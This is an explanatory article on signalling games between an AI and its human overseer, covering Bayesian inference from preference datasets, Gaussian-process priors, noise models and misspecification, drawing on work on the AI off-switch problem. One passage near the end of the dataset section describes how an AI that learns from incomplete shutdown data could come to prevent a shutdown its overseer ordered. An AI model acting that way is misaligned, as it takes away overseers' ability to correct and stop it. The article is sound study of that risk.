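# Signalling games between an AI and a human overseer: how messages about preferences change the AI's beliefs and actions

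## What a signalling game is, and how an overseer and an AI play one

A signalling game is a model of communication between two players, a sender who knows a fact that matters to both and a receiver who doesn't know it. The sender sends a message, and the receiver sees the message and then has to act. Economists use such games to study hiring and central banks, biologists to study how nestlings beg for food, and philosophers to study how words get their meanings. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the model to a person who tells an AI system about her preferences before it acts on her behalf.

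*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a longer paper on the same problem, gives a customer-service example. A customer of an online shop asks for a refund because the product he bought is defective. The employee handling the complaint intends to refund him immediately. Suppose her AI assistant has found an alternative, which is to ask the customer to ship the product back so that the shop can inspect it first. The refund is the status quo, meaning what happens if the AI does nothing, and the inspection is the proposal. The employee is the AI's overseer. The AI should serve her preferences, but only she knows which option she prefers.

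Suppose the overseer is one of two types, where a type is whatever a player knows privately. Type 1 values the proposal at +1, type 2 values it at −1, and both value the status quo at 0. The AI doesn't know which type it is serving, but it knows that type 1 has probability 0.6 and type 2 has probability 0.4. These probabilities are its prior. The AI's payoff equals the overseer's, so both players want the AI to carry out the proposal for type 1 and keep the status quo for type 2.

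### The order of play

The game runs as follows:

1. Nature, which is the game theorist's name for chance, draws the overseer's type.
2. The overseer learns her type and sends a message.
3. The AI sees the message but not the type, and chooses an action.
4. If the AI has chosen to defer, the overseer accepts the proposal or stops it.

An ordinary signalling game ends after the third step. Benavoli and colleagues call theirs a "modified" signalling game because they added the fourth. Their AI can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to the overseer, who gets a second move only if the AI defers.

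That second move can make the message unnecessary. If the overseer never makes mistakes and deferring doesn't lower the payoff, the AI can defer every time. Type 1 will accept the proposal and get 1, type 2 will stop it and get 0, and the expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the highest possible in this game. Messages matter when deferring is imperfect, for instance because the overseer sometimes picks the option she values less, or because deferring takes time she needs for other things. To isolate the effect of messages, the example from here on leaves out deferring and lets the AI either carry out the proposal or keep the status quo. The overseer can send one of two messages, "proposal" or "status quo".

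### What counts as an equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan that assigns a message to each type the overseer might be, or an action to each message the AI might receive. With two types, two messages and two actions, each player has four strategies, which makes sixteen pairs. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the usual way to pick out the stable pairs. It consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs for the AI, which must meet three requirements.

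The receiver must have a belief after every message, including messages that no type sends. A belief here is a probability for each type.

The AI must choose the action with the highest expected payoff given its belief. If it assigns probability q to type 1, the proposal has an expected payoff of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, while the status quo has a payoff of 0. The AI therefore carries out the proposal when q is above one half and keeps the status quo when q is below it. Each type of overseer must choose the message that is best for her, given how the AI will respond. In the game with deferring, she must also make the best choice between accepting and stopping the proposal.

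The last requirement ties the AI's beliefs to the overseer's strategy. After any message that some type does send, the belief must follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. When each type sends one definite message, the rule is easy to apply: discard the types that would have sent something else, and scale up the probabilities of the remaining types until they sum to one. For a type t that sends message m,

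p(t | m) = p(t) / (total prior probability of all types that send m),

and for every other type the probability is zero. The result is the AI's posterior, its probabilities after the message.

What the AI should conclude from "proposal" therefore depends on what the other type would have sent, so no message has a meaning by itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point about robots that watch a person act. The change in the robot's belief depends on both the action it saw and the person's whole strategy, because the strategy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal.

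Bayes' rule is undefined after a message that no type sends. If both types always send "proposal", the types that send "status quo" have a total prior probability of zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Course notes therefore tend to add a qualification. In Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, beliefs have to agree with Bayes' rule "whenever possible". In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the receiver may hold any belief about the types after a message that nobody sends, but its action must still be a best reply to that belief.

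This weaker condition does exclude empty threats. Suppose the AI had a third action worth −2 to both types, such as deleting the customer's file. If the AI's strategy were to delete the file whenever the overseer sent "status quo", both types would send "proposal" to avoid the deletion. The AI would never have to carry out the threat, so making it would not lower its payoff. But no belief about the overseer makes deletion the best action, so perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not allow this strategy. When several actions are each best under some belief, the condition does not determine which one the AI takes, so the person who builds the model has to choose.

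### Four equilibria in one small game

Four of the sixteen strategy pairs in the example are equilibria. In two of them the message reveals the overseer's type, and in the other two it reveals nothing. The table shows both informative equilibria, one of the uninformative ones, and a mismatched pair that is not an equilibrium.

| | Type 1 sends | Type 2 sends | AI's action after "proposal" | AI's action after "status quo" | Expected payoff |
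|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | "proposal" | "status quo" | carry out | keep status quo | 0.6 |
| Mirror image | "status quo" | "proposal" | keep status quo | carry out | 0.6 |
| Pooling | "proposal" | "proposal" | carry out | carry out | 0.2 |
| Mismatch | "proposal" | "status quo" | keep status quo | carry out | −0.4 |

In the separating equilibrium each type sends a different message, so the AI's posterior for type 1 is 1 after "proposal" and 0 after "status quo". The AI carries out the proposal only in the first case. Neither type gains by switching messages, since type 1 would get 0 instead of 1 and type 2 would get −1 instead of 0. The expected payoff is 0.6, as high as with perfect deferring.

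A separating equilibrium needs at least as many messages as types. Two messages are enough here, but if the overseer's type is a whole utility function, there are infinitely many possible types, and no finite list of her choices can distinguish them all.

Swapping the two messages gives another separating equilibrium. Type 1 sends "status quo", type 2 sends "proposal", and the AI interprets each message as the opposite of its English meaning. The calculations are the same with the words exchanged, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer the ordinary code to the inverted one.

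In the pooling equilibrium, both types send "proposal", so the AI learns nothing and keeps its prior of 0.6 for type 1. Carrying out the proposal is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is better than 0, so the AI always does it. The average is 0.4 lower than in the separating equilibrium because type 2 gets a proposal she values at −1.

Type 2 would like to avoid this outcome by sending "status quo". Whether she can depends on what the AI would believe after that unexpected message, which Bayes' rule does not determine. If the AI then thought type 2 more likely than not, it would keep the status quo, so type 2 would gain by sending the message and the pooling equilibrium would fail. If the AI's belief stayed at 0.6, it would carry out the proposal anyway, and type 2 would gain nothing by sending the message. Both beliefs are permissible, so the pooling equilibrium exists, supported by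 the second belief.

The same outcome can occur without arbitrary beliefs about a message that is never sent. Suppose each type tosses a coin and sends either message with probability one half. Both messages are then sent, so Bayes' rule applies to both, and it gives the AI a belief of 0.6 after either one. The AI is right to ignore the message, and the overseer therefore has no reason to stop tossing coins. Game theorists call this babbling. Partly informative equilibria, in which a message narrows the types down without identifying one, become important when the players' interests differ.

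The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in *Convention* (1969). In a Lewis signalling game, each state of the world has one correct action, and both players want the receiver to take it. Lewis wanted to explain how signals could have meanings without anyone first agreeing on them, since an agreement would already need a language. He argued that a meaning is a convention, a regularity people keep to because others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), on most accounts a convention has alternatives that would in some sense be equally good. For example, Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it.

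As with traffic, having two good equilibria can be worse than having one, because the players may follow different ones. In the last row of the table, the overseer uses the ordinary code and the AI uses the inverted one, so type 1 gets the status quo and type 2 gets the proposal. The expected payoff is −0.4, which is worse than babbling and worse than an AI that never does anything, even though both players want the same outcome.

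### Cheap talk and costly signals

The messages in the example are cheap talk, which means they affect payoffs only through the receiver's reply. They still raise the expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.6. They work because type 2 has nothing to gain by pretending to be type 1, since the AI would then do what she wants to avoid.

Job applicants are in a different position, because all of them want the employer to think they are able. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, the employer cannot observe ability, but schooling is more of a burden for less able applicants, so a long enough education is worthwhile only for the able ones. The employer can then use a degree to tell the two types apart, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

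Benavoli and colleagues begin with cheap talk and later add a cost that grows with the length of the overseer's message. This cost represents her time and effort. Unlike the cost of schooling in Spence's model, it does not stop one type from imitating another.

### The assistance game

Much of the economics of signalling concerns players whose interests conflict, but in an assistance game the players' interests are the same by definition. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter that only the human observes, although both players know the prior probabilities of its possible values. The game can last for many steps, and both players act at each one.

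The paper's title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the observer should not adopt those wants as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant that inferred a human's hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player. This change makes signalling possible, because only a player can choose her actions based on what the AI will conclude from them.

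Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has summed up the approach in three principles, which Benavoli and colleagues take as their starting point. The AI's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the signalling game, the first principle gives the receiver (the AI) the same payoff as the sender (the human), the second gives the sender a type that the receiver does not know, and the third makes the sender's behaviour the message. In an earlier Bayesian version of the problem, chance decided whether the AI was uncertain and whether the human was rational. Benavoli and colleagues criticise that version because the AI never learned anything about the human's preferences.

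In their version, the overseer's type consists of her utility function, which gives a value to every option, and the random errors in her choices. Her message is a preference dataset, a list of option sets with the option she chose from each. The AI knows the dataset, the proposal and the status quo. Both players also know the prior over utility functions and how large the overseer's errors tend to be, and each knows that the other knows. This last assumption simplifies the mathematics, but few users of an AI system could describe what it assumed about them before they gave it any information.

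Another assumption matters more for the equilibria. Benavoli and colleagues at first allow each type to send only one message, the dataset that her utility function and her errors produce. The overseer then has no choice about what to send, which rules out the mirror image and babbling because the relation between types and messages is fixed before play begins. The first half of their analysis is therefore about how a receiver should interpret evidence, and hardly about the sender's strategy. They relax the restriction only later, when they ask whether the overseer would want to send a different dataset.

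Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle multiple equilibria differently, by looking for the pair of strategies with the highest expected reward. This is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her own preferences. They note that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, since a real system would have to cope with a human who may be following a different strategy. In the small example, this is the risk of ending up at −0.4.

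*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a prior agreement helps. The same two players repeat a game for T rounds. In every round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. Lewis's games are a special case, but in general the human's action produces reward directly as well as serving as a message. Someone who starts chopping onions shows her assistant what she is cooking and also helps get dinner ready. The action that best informs the assistant may not be the one that directly produces the most reward.

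This setting is difficult partly because there are so many possible strategies. Two types, two messages and two actions gave sixteen pairs of strategies, but ten of each give 10²⁰. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They then measure how far the players fall short of that 63 per cent over a game of T rounds. If the players have agreed on nothing beforehand, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to T to the power 3/4. If they share a code that lets the human tell the assistant how to read her actions from then on, it grows roughly with the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall would be 1,000 without the code and 100 with it. These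 are guarantees for particular algorithms, and the researchers leave open whether players without a shared code could do equally well.

It is hard to say whether the results carry over to a real assistant, since the number of possible preferences can be far greater than in these examples. The environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving assistance games at larger scale, has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, compared with around ten in earlier work. No overseer and AI could agree on a separate signal for each of them. When an AI learns from a preference dataset, its designers provide the signalling code instead, by specifying how probable each choice would be for each type of overseer.

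## What a dataset of preferences tells the AI about the overseer

The AI has to infer the overseer's preferences from the overseer's choices. To do this, it needs a model of how an overseer with given preferences would choose.

In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, an error shifts how good each option seems to the overseer whenever she compares two of them. If ν(x) is the utility she gives to option x, she chooses z over y when

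ν(z) + n(z) > ν(y) + n(y),

where n(z) and n(y) are the errors. Each error is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, she always picks the option she values more. The type includes the errors because they help to determine which dataset she sends, and also what she does later if the AI defers to her.

In the refund example, an entry in the overseer's preference dataset might show that she asked for the product back when she could also have refunded the customer at once or refused the refund. If she made no error, she prefers asking for the product back to both of the other options, but the entry does not show how she ranks those two.

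The analysis is simplest when every option set is a pair and the overseer has to choose one option, even if she would rather leave them unranked. Each pair then has two possible answers, so n pairs allow 2ⁿ datasets. Eight pairs allow 256 datasets, and thirty allow about a billion.

### Datasets that fit no ranking

Suppose the overseer compares every pair of three options, A, B and C, once. The three comparisons can produce eight datasets, six of which each match one of the six possible rankings of the options. The other two are cycles, in which the overseer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or makes the opposite choice each time. No utility function can produce a cycle, since ν(A) would have to be greater than itself.

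Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, state two general conditions for consistent preferences. First, a person cannot prefer x to y and y to x. Second, if she does not prefer x to z and does not prefer z to y, then she does not prefer x to y. For a finite number of options, her preferences meet both conditions exactly when some utility function represents them.

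As the number of options grows, consistent datasets become a smaller share of the possible ones. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion datasets, but only 3.6 million of them fit a ranking. If the overseer answered at random, her answers would fit a ranking about once in ten million attempts.

An AI that assumes error-free choices cannot learn from a cycle. The cycle has probability zero under every utility function, so Bayes' rule is undefined, as it was after a message that no type sends. The players in the small game never used such messages, but real people produce cycles. Someone who barely distinguishes three options, and in effect chooses at random between each pair, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

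If the AI's model includes errors, every dataset has some probability, so the AI always has a posterior. The model then treats every cycle as the result of at least one mistake, but the overseer's preferences could really be cyclical. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe an alternative that drops the utility function and instead learns a function from each pair of options to the one the overseer prefers. Economists have used functions of this kind to represent preferences that are not transitive. However, the AI then no longer assumes that the choices are consistent, so it needs a large dataset to learn whatever consistency they have.

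### From choices to a posterior

For a dataset D, the AI's posterior over utility functions is

p(ν | D) = p(D | ν) × p(ν) / p(D).

Here p(ν) is the prior and p(D | ν) is the likelihood, the probability that an overseer with utility function ν would send D. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

This is the rule from the small game in another form. A utility function and a full set of errors together determine one dataset, so the AI could discard every combination that would have produced a different dataset. But it only needs to infer the overseer's utility function, not her errors. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the sets of errors that would have led an overseer with utility function ν to send D, and the sum is the likelihood.

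If the overseer makes no errors, the likelihood is 1 if ν agrees with every choice in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Each comparison rules out some utility functions and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For example, if the six rankings of A, B and C are initially equally likely, a choice of A over B leaves three, each with probability one third. If she then chooses B over C, only one ranking is left. Benavoli and colleagues assume that no two options have exactly the same utility, because this likelihood would assign probability zero to both answers if two options were tied.

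With errors, the overseer chooses z over y when n(y) − n(z) is less than ν(z) − ν(y). The difference between two independent normal errors is itself normal, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and therefore standard deviation √2σ. So the probability that she chooses z is

Φ((ν(z) − ν(y)) / (√2σ)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a. If the two options are equally good, she chooses each half of the time. If they differ by σ she picks the better one 76 per cent of the time, and this rises to 92 per cent for a difference of 2σ and 98 per cent for 3σ.

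The February 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues mistakenly has σ instead of √2σ in this formula, which would give 84 per cent for a difference of σ. The December paper's correction also makes the model consistent, because the February paper's formulas for the AI's expected payoffs already contained 2σ². Many machine learning systems use a logistic curve instead of Φ, and Benavoli and colleagues consider the two very similar in practice.

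The likelihood of the dataset is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. This holds only if the overseer's errors are independent from one comparison to the next. If each option's error stayed the same throughout, her choices would follow the utility function ν + n and never form a cycle. With independent errors and σ = 1, an overseer who values three options at 0, 1 and 2 and compares each pair once produces a cycle about 10 per cent of the time.

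The two types from the small game, who value the proposal at +1 and −1, show how the multiplication works. The AI's prior for type 1 is again 0.6. Suppose each type reports the option she prefers with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.84. The overseer compares the proposal with the status quo three times.

| Reports for proposal and status quo | Likelihood for type 1 | Likelihood for type 2 | Posterior for type 1 |
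|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.27 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.02 |

The likelihoods are for one particular order of reports. In the first row, type 1 gives three correct reports with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and type 2 gives three wrong ones with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The posterior probability of type 1 is 0.6 × 0.512 / (0.6 × 0.512 + 0.4 × 0.008), or about 0.99.

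The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds for type 1 are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each report in favour of the proposal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each report against it divides them by 4. Two reports for and one against therefore have the same effect as a single report for, giving odds of 6 and a probability of 0.86. This calculation assumes that errors in the reports are independent. If the overseer misunderstood the proposal and mistakenly favoured it in all three reports for the same reason, the AI would be far too confident in assigning type 1 a probability of 0.99.

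### A prior over utility functions

With two types, the prior is a single number, but an overseer's utility function can have infinitely many shapes, and the AI needs a prior over all of them. Benavoli and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite list of options have a joint normal distribution, defined by the expected utility of each option, usually zero, and the covariance between the utilities of any two options.

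A function called the kernel supplies the covariances. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s² is the prior variance of each utility. The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly utility can change from one option to the next. If ℓ is 1, the utilities of options 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, which falls to 0.61 for options 1 apart and to 0.01 for options 3 apart. So if the AI learns that the overseer likes one option, it also expects her to like the neighbouring ones, while its beliefs about distant options hardly change. Designers commonly set s and ℓ to the values that make the observed dataset most probable.

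Both papers by Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the method with options numbered from 1 to 9. In the February paper the number is the amount of butter in a risotto, and in the December paper it stands for an act in the customer-service problem. The overseer has a hidden utility curve over these numbers and makes eight error-free choices:

- 6.5 over 3.5
- 7 over 5
- 6.5 over 5.5
- 3.5 over 8.5
- 1 over 9
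- 7 over 1.5
- 4.5 over 7.5
- 3.5 over 4

The AI starts from a Gaussian process and discards every curve that disagrees with any of the overseer's choices. The resulting distribution is no longer exactly a Gaussian process, because each comparison cuts off part of it and leaves it lopsided. Benavoli and colleagues approximate it with another Gaussian process to derive formulas for the AI's decision.

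The eight choices by themselves determine rather little about the overseer's preferences. They involve 12 amounts of butter, which form 66 pairs, and the overseer has ranked eight of these pairs directly. Two more rankings follow by transitivity, because the overseer prefers 6.5 to 3.5, and 3.5 to both 8.5 and 4. The dataset leaves the other 56 pairs unranked. Of the 479 million ways to rank 12 amounts, one in 180 agrees with the dataset.

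The comparisons also divide the 12 amounts into four groups, with nothing to connect one group to another:

| Best amount in the group | Amounts it beats |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3.5, 5.5, 4, 8.5 |
| 7 | 5, 1.5 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 |

The overseer's choices are consistent with any of the four best amounts being her favourite among the twelve. For example, the AI never sees her choose between 6.5 and 7. It can still form a belief about them, because the prior's kernel makes it likely that amounts this close together have similar utilities. The AI also has to rely on the prior alone for the amounts between 1.5 and 3.5, since she has compared none of them with anything.

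The eight pairs contain no loop, so each of the 256 possible datasets of the overseer's answers fits some ranking. An AI therefore could not use these questions to detect that she makes mistakes, because her mistakes would never produce a contradiction.

Benavoli and colleagues then increase the dataset to 30 comparisons. The posterior mean still differs from the hidden curve, but they report that both curves produce the same preferences. Thirty comparisons could establish this for every pair of numbers between 1 and 9 only under the assumption that utility changes smoothly. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the remaining difference between the curves.

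### How much the overseer prefers one option to another

An overseer who values three options at 1, 2 and 3 makes the same error-free choices as one who values them at 1, 2 and 300. Any change to an overseer's utility function that preserves the order of the options also preserves every choice. The AI can therefore learn her ranking from error-free comparisons, but not how strongly she prefers one option to another.

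The AI's posterior still contains definite utilities, and their scale comes from the prior. Suppose the overseer makes one error-free choice between two distant options whose utilities are independent, each with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The posterior means are then 0.56 for the option she chose and −0.56 for the other, a difference of 1.13. If the prior standard deviation were 2, the same choice would give a difference of 2.26. If the options were only 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 and a length-scale of 1, the same choice would give a difference of 0.39.

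When an action has an uncertain result, the AI may need to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the overseer ranks them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 0 and a risky action leads to a loss of 10 or a win, each with probability one half. An overseer who compares the three outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000. But the risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10, so the AI cannot tell from her choices which action to take.

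The same difficulty arises when the proposal's result is certain and the AI is unsure only about the overseer's type. Suppose the AI thinks that with probability 0.3 the overseer values the proposal 10 above the status quo, and with probability 0.7 she values it 1 below. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, so the AI should carry it out. If the gain for the first type were 1 instead of 10, the expected gain would be −0.4 and the AI should keep the status quo. Error-free comparisons fit a gain of 10 and a gain of 1 equally well, so the AI's action would depend on a number its designers supplied.

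The AI can learn the missing number by having the overseer compare gambles. If she judges gambles by their expected utility and chooses the risky action over the safe one, the win must be worth more than 10 to her. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) restates a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that preferences over all gambles of this kind determine the utilities of the outcomes, except for the zero point and the unit of measurement. The options in Benavoli and colleagues' model can also be gambles, since the result of an act may depend on facts that the overseer doesn't know. But the model doesn't require her utility for a gamble to be the average of her utilities for its outcomes, so it treats a choice between gambles like any other comparison between two options.

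The AI can also learn from the overseer's mistakes. In the noisy model she errs more often when two options are close in value, so the frequency of her errors indicates how far apart they are. If she chooses z over y in 76 per cent of a very long series of comparisons, the difference in value must be σ, and if she does so in 92 per cent, it must be 2σ. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic errors, and conclude that noisy comparisons can reveal more about an overseer's utilities than perfect ones.

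They also point out that the result requires unlimited data, with every pair repeated often enough to reveal the exact probability of each answer, and errors that take exactly the assumed form. An overseer who answered 20 per cent of questions wrongly, regardless of their importance, would eventually reveal her ranking but not how strong her preferences are.

With realistic amounts of data, the estimates are rough. If she chooses z in 76 out of 100 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.65σ to 1.4σ. Large differences are harder to measure because mistakes are rarer. She would choose the worse option about once in 430 comparisons if the difference were 4σ, and once in 4,900 if it were 5σ. The AI could not distinguish the two from 30 choices and would have to rely on its prior.

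### Why it matters which pairs she compares

Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can reveal different amounts about an overseer's preferences. Suppose the overseer ranks A above B and B above C, and makes no errors. If she compares A with B and B with C, the AI can infer the whole ranking. If she instead compares A with B and A with C, the AI learns that A is best but not how she ranks B and C.

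Whichever pairs are selected, datasets can distinguish every possible ranking only if there are at least as many possible datasets as rankings, just as a separating equilibrium needs at least as many messages as types. In an example from Benavoli and Azzimonti, Alice compares home temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. These 16 temperatures have about 21 trillion possible rankings, so telling them all apart takes at least 45 two-way choices. Alice makes only 19, out of 120 possible pairs.

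After her 19 choices, any of six temperatures could still be her favourite: 12, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 degrees. She never compares 17 or 18 with anything, and she never chooses another temperature over 12, 16, 19 or 20. A smooth prior helps the AI fill the gaps, but her true utility curve has three separate peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. If the AI assumed too large a length-scale, it could smooth over a peak that she had not been asked about. A Gaussian process also shows where the AI is most uncertain, which can help it choose the next pair.

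For an AI that acts over many steps, what the dataset reveals depends on whether the overseer compares whole courses of action or parts of them. Skalse and colleagues consider an overseer who assigns a reward to every step and compares sequences by their total reward, with later rewards discounted. Suppose she makes logistic errors of known size and the AI has unlimited data. If she can compare any fragments of behaviour, her choices determine the reward of every possible step. She can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero, so how often she chooses the step reveals its reward.

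If the overseer compares only complete sequences from the starting point, different rewards can fit the same choices. For example, suppose an extra reward for entering a room is always cancelled by an equal penalty for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, the total for any trip through the room stays the same, so comparisons of complete trips cannot reveal whether the extra reward exists. This uncertainty is harmless if the AI only has to find the best complete course of action in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same choice. In the gamble with the unknown win, the uncertainty matters because the remaining possibilities call for different actions.

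A dataset can also omit the circumstances of the overseer's choices. In the December paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider an AI that learns from choices whether its overseer wants it to shut down. She prefers shutdown when she has ordered it and prefers the AI to keep running otherwise. Suppose she compares the two 100 times, having ordered a shutdown in 70 cases, and the dataset records her choices but not her orders. The AI sees 70 choices for shutdown and 30 against. Under the noisy model, it would infer a moderate preference for shutdown, of about 0.74σ, and treat the other 30 choices as mistakes, although she made none. It would then have a reason to cause its own shutdown when nobody had ordered one. If the proportions were reversed, it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown that she had ordered. If the dataset records the orders, the AI can learn the right pattern, but it still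 needs enough examples to tell that her preference about shutdown depends on the order and not on the task it is doing.

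## When the AI has the wrong model of how the overseer chooses

The AI in the shutdown example applied Bayes' rule correctly and still misjudged its overseer, because its data left out the orders that explained her choices. An AI's posterior is only as accurate as its model of the sender, which can be wrong about which preferences are common (the prior), how often the overseer makes mistakes (the noise level), or what her choices express.

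### Wrong priors and wrong noise levels

A wrong prior does the most damage when the AI has little data. Suppose one overseer in ten is type 1, who values the proposal at +1, and the rest value it at −1, but the AI's prior for type 1 is 0.6. Its odds for type 1 are then 13.5 times too high. Without a message, it would carry out the proposal for every overseer, for an average payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If each type reports the option she prefers with probability 0.8, each report multiplies or divides the odds by 4. Two matching reports therefore change the odds by a factor of 16, which is larger than the error in the prior. A wrong prior lasts longer when the data cannot correct it, for instance when it concerns options the overseer never compared.

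If the AI misjudges how noisy the overseer's reports are, it becomes too confident or too cautious. Suppose her reports are right only 60 per cent of the time, but the AI thinks they are right 80 per cent of the time. She compares the proposal with the status quo ten times and favours the proposal in six. Starting from a correct prior of 0.6 for type 1, the AI should raise that probability to 0.77, but it raises it to 0.96. With enough reports it would still identify the right type, since most of them are correct.

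The noise level matters more when the AI has to infer how strongly she prefers something. Suppose she values a fair refund 3 units above an unfair one, but judges refunds at the end of a long shift, when σ is 3. She values a polite email 1 unit above a curt one, and judges emails in the morning, when σ is 1. In both cases she chooses the better option 76 per cent of the time. An AI that assumes the same σ for both would conclude that she cares equally about fair refunds and polite emails, and more data would make it more confident in that mistake.

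### One mistake counted five times

Errors do the most harm when the overseer repeats them for the same reason. Suppose she is type 2, who values the proposal at −1, but wrongly believes that the shop pays for return shipping. She compares the inspection with the immediate refund five times and favours the inspection every time.

An AI that treats the overseer's errors as independent multiplies its prior odds of 1.5 by 4 for each of five identical reports. The odds become 1,536 to 1, and the probability of type 1 is 0.9993. But if one overseer in five has a misunderstanding that reverses all her reports, and the others make no mistakes, then five identical reports contain no more information than one. The odds should be 6 to 1 and the probability 0.86.

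A forecaster is calibrated if the events it considers 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time. This AI is badly calibrated, although its arithmetic is correct. Among overseers who send five reports for the proposal, one in seven is type 2, but the AI estimates that only one in 1,537 is.

A little doubt about independence would help a great deal. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.1 to a single misunderstanding deciding all the reports, and 0.9 to independent errors. Its posterior for type 1 is 0.965 after five reports for the proposal, but only 0.87 after twenty. Independent errors at a rate of 20 per cent would almost certainly have produced some reports against the proposal by then, so complete agreement suggests a common cause.

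A person's choices can also mislead the AI when she plans differently than it assumes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various planning biases and compared two ways of inferring their rewards. One took the person's actual bias into account, and the other always assumed that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the differences between the biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. The AI assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

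### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

The AI cannot always learn both the overseer's biases and her preferences from her reports, however many she sends. In the small example, a type 1 overseer who reports her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time produces every possible dataset with the same probability as a type 2 overseer who reports correctly 20 per cent of the time.

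Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume, in the AI's favour, that it already knows what the human would do in every situation. The AI then has to explain her behaviour using a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce it.

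Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with the overseer's behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs what she does. The AI therefore cannot rule out a reward function under which its plan would lose at least half as much reward as in the worst possible case.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

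- The human wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out reversed preferences either. If we negate the reward function in a sensible explanation of her behaviour and have the planner negate it again, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer.

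These proofs depend on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the sensible explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is much longer than the three above. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

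The proof's conclusion depends on allowing every conceivable planner, so it does not make preference learning hopeless. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data.

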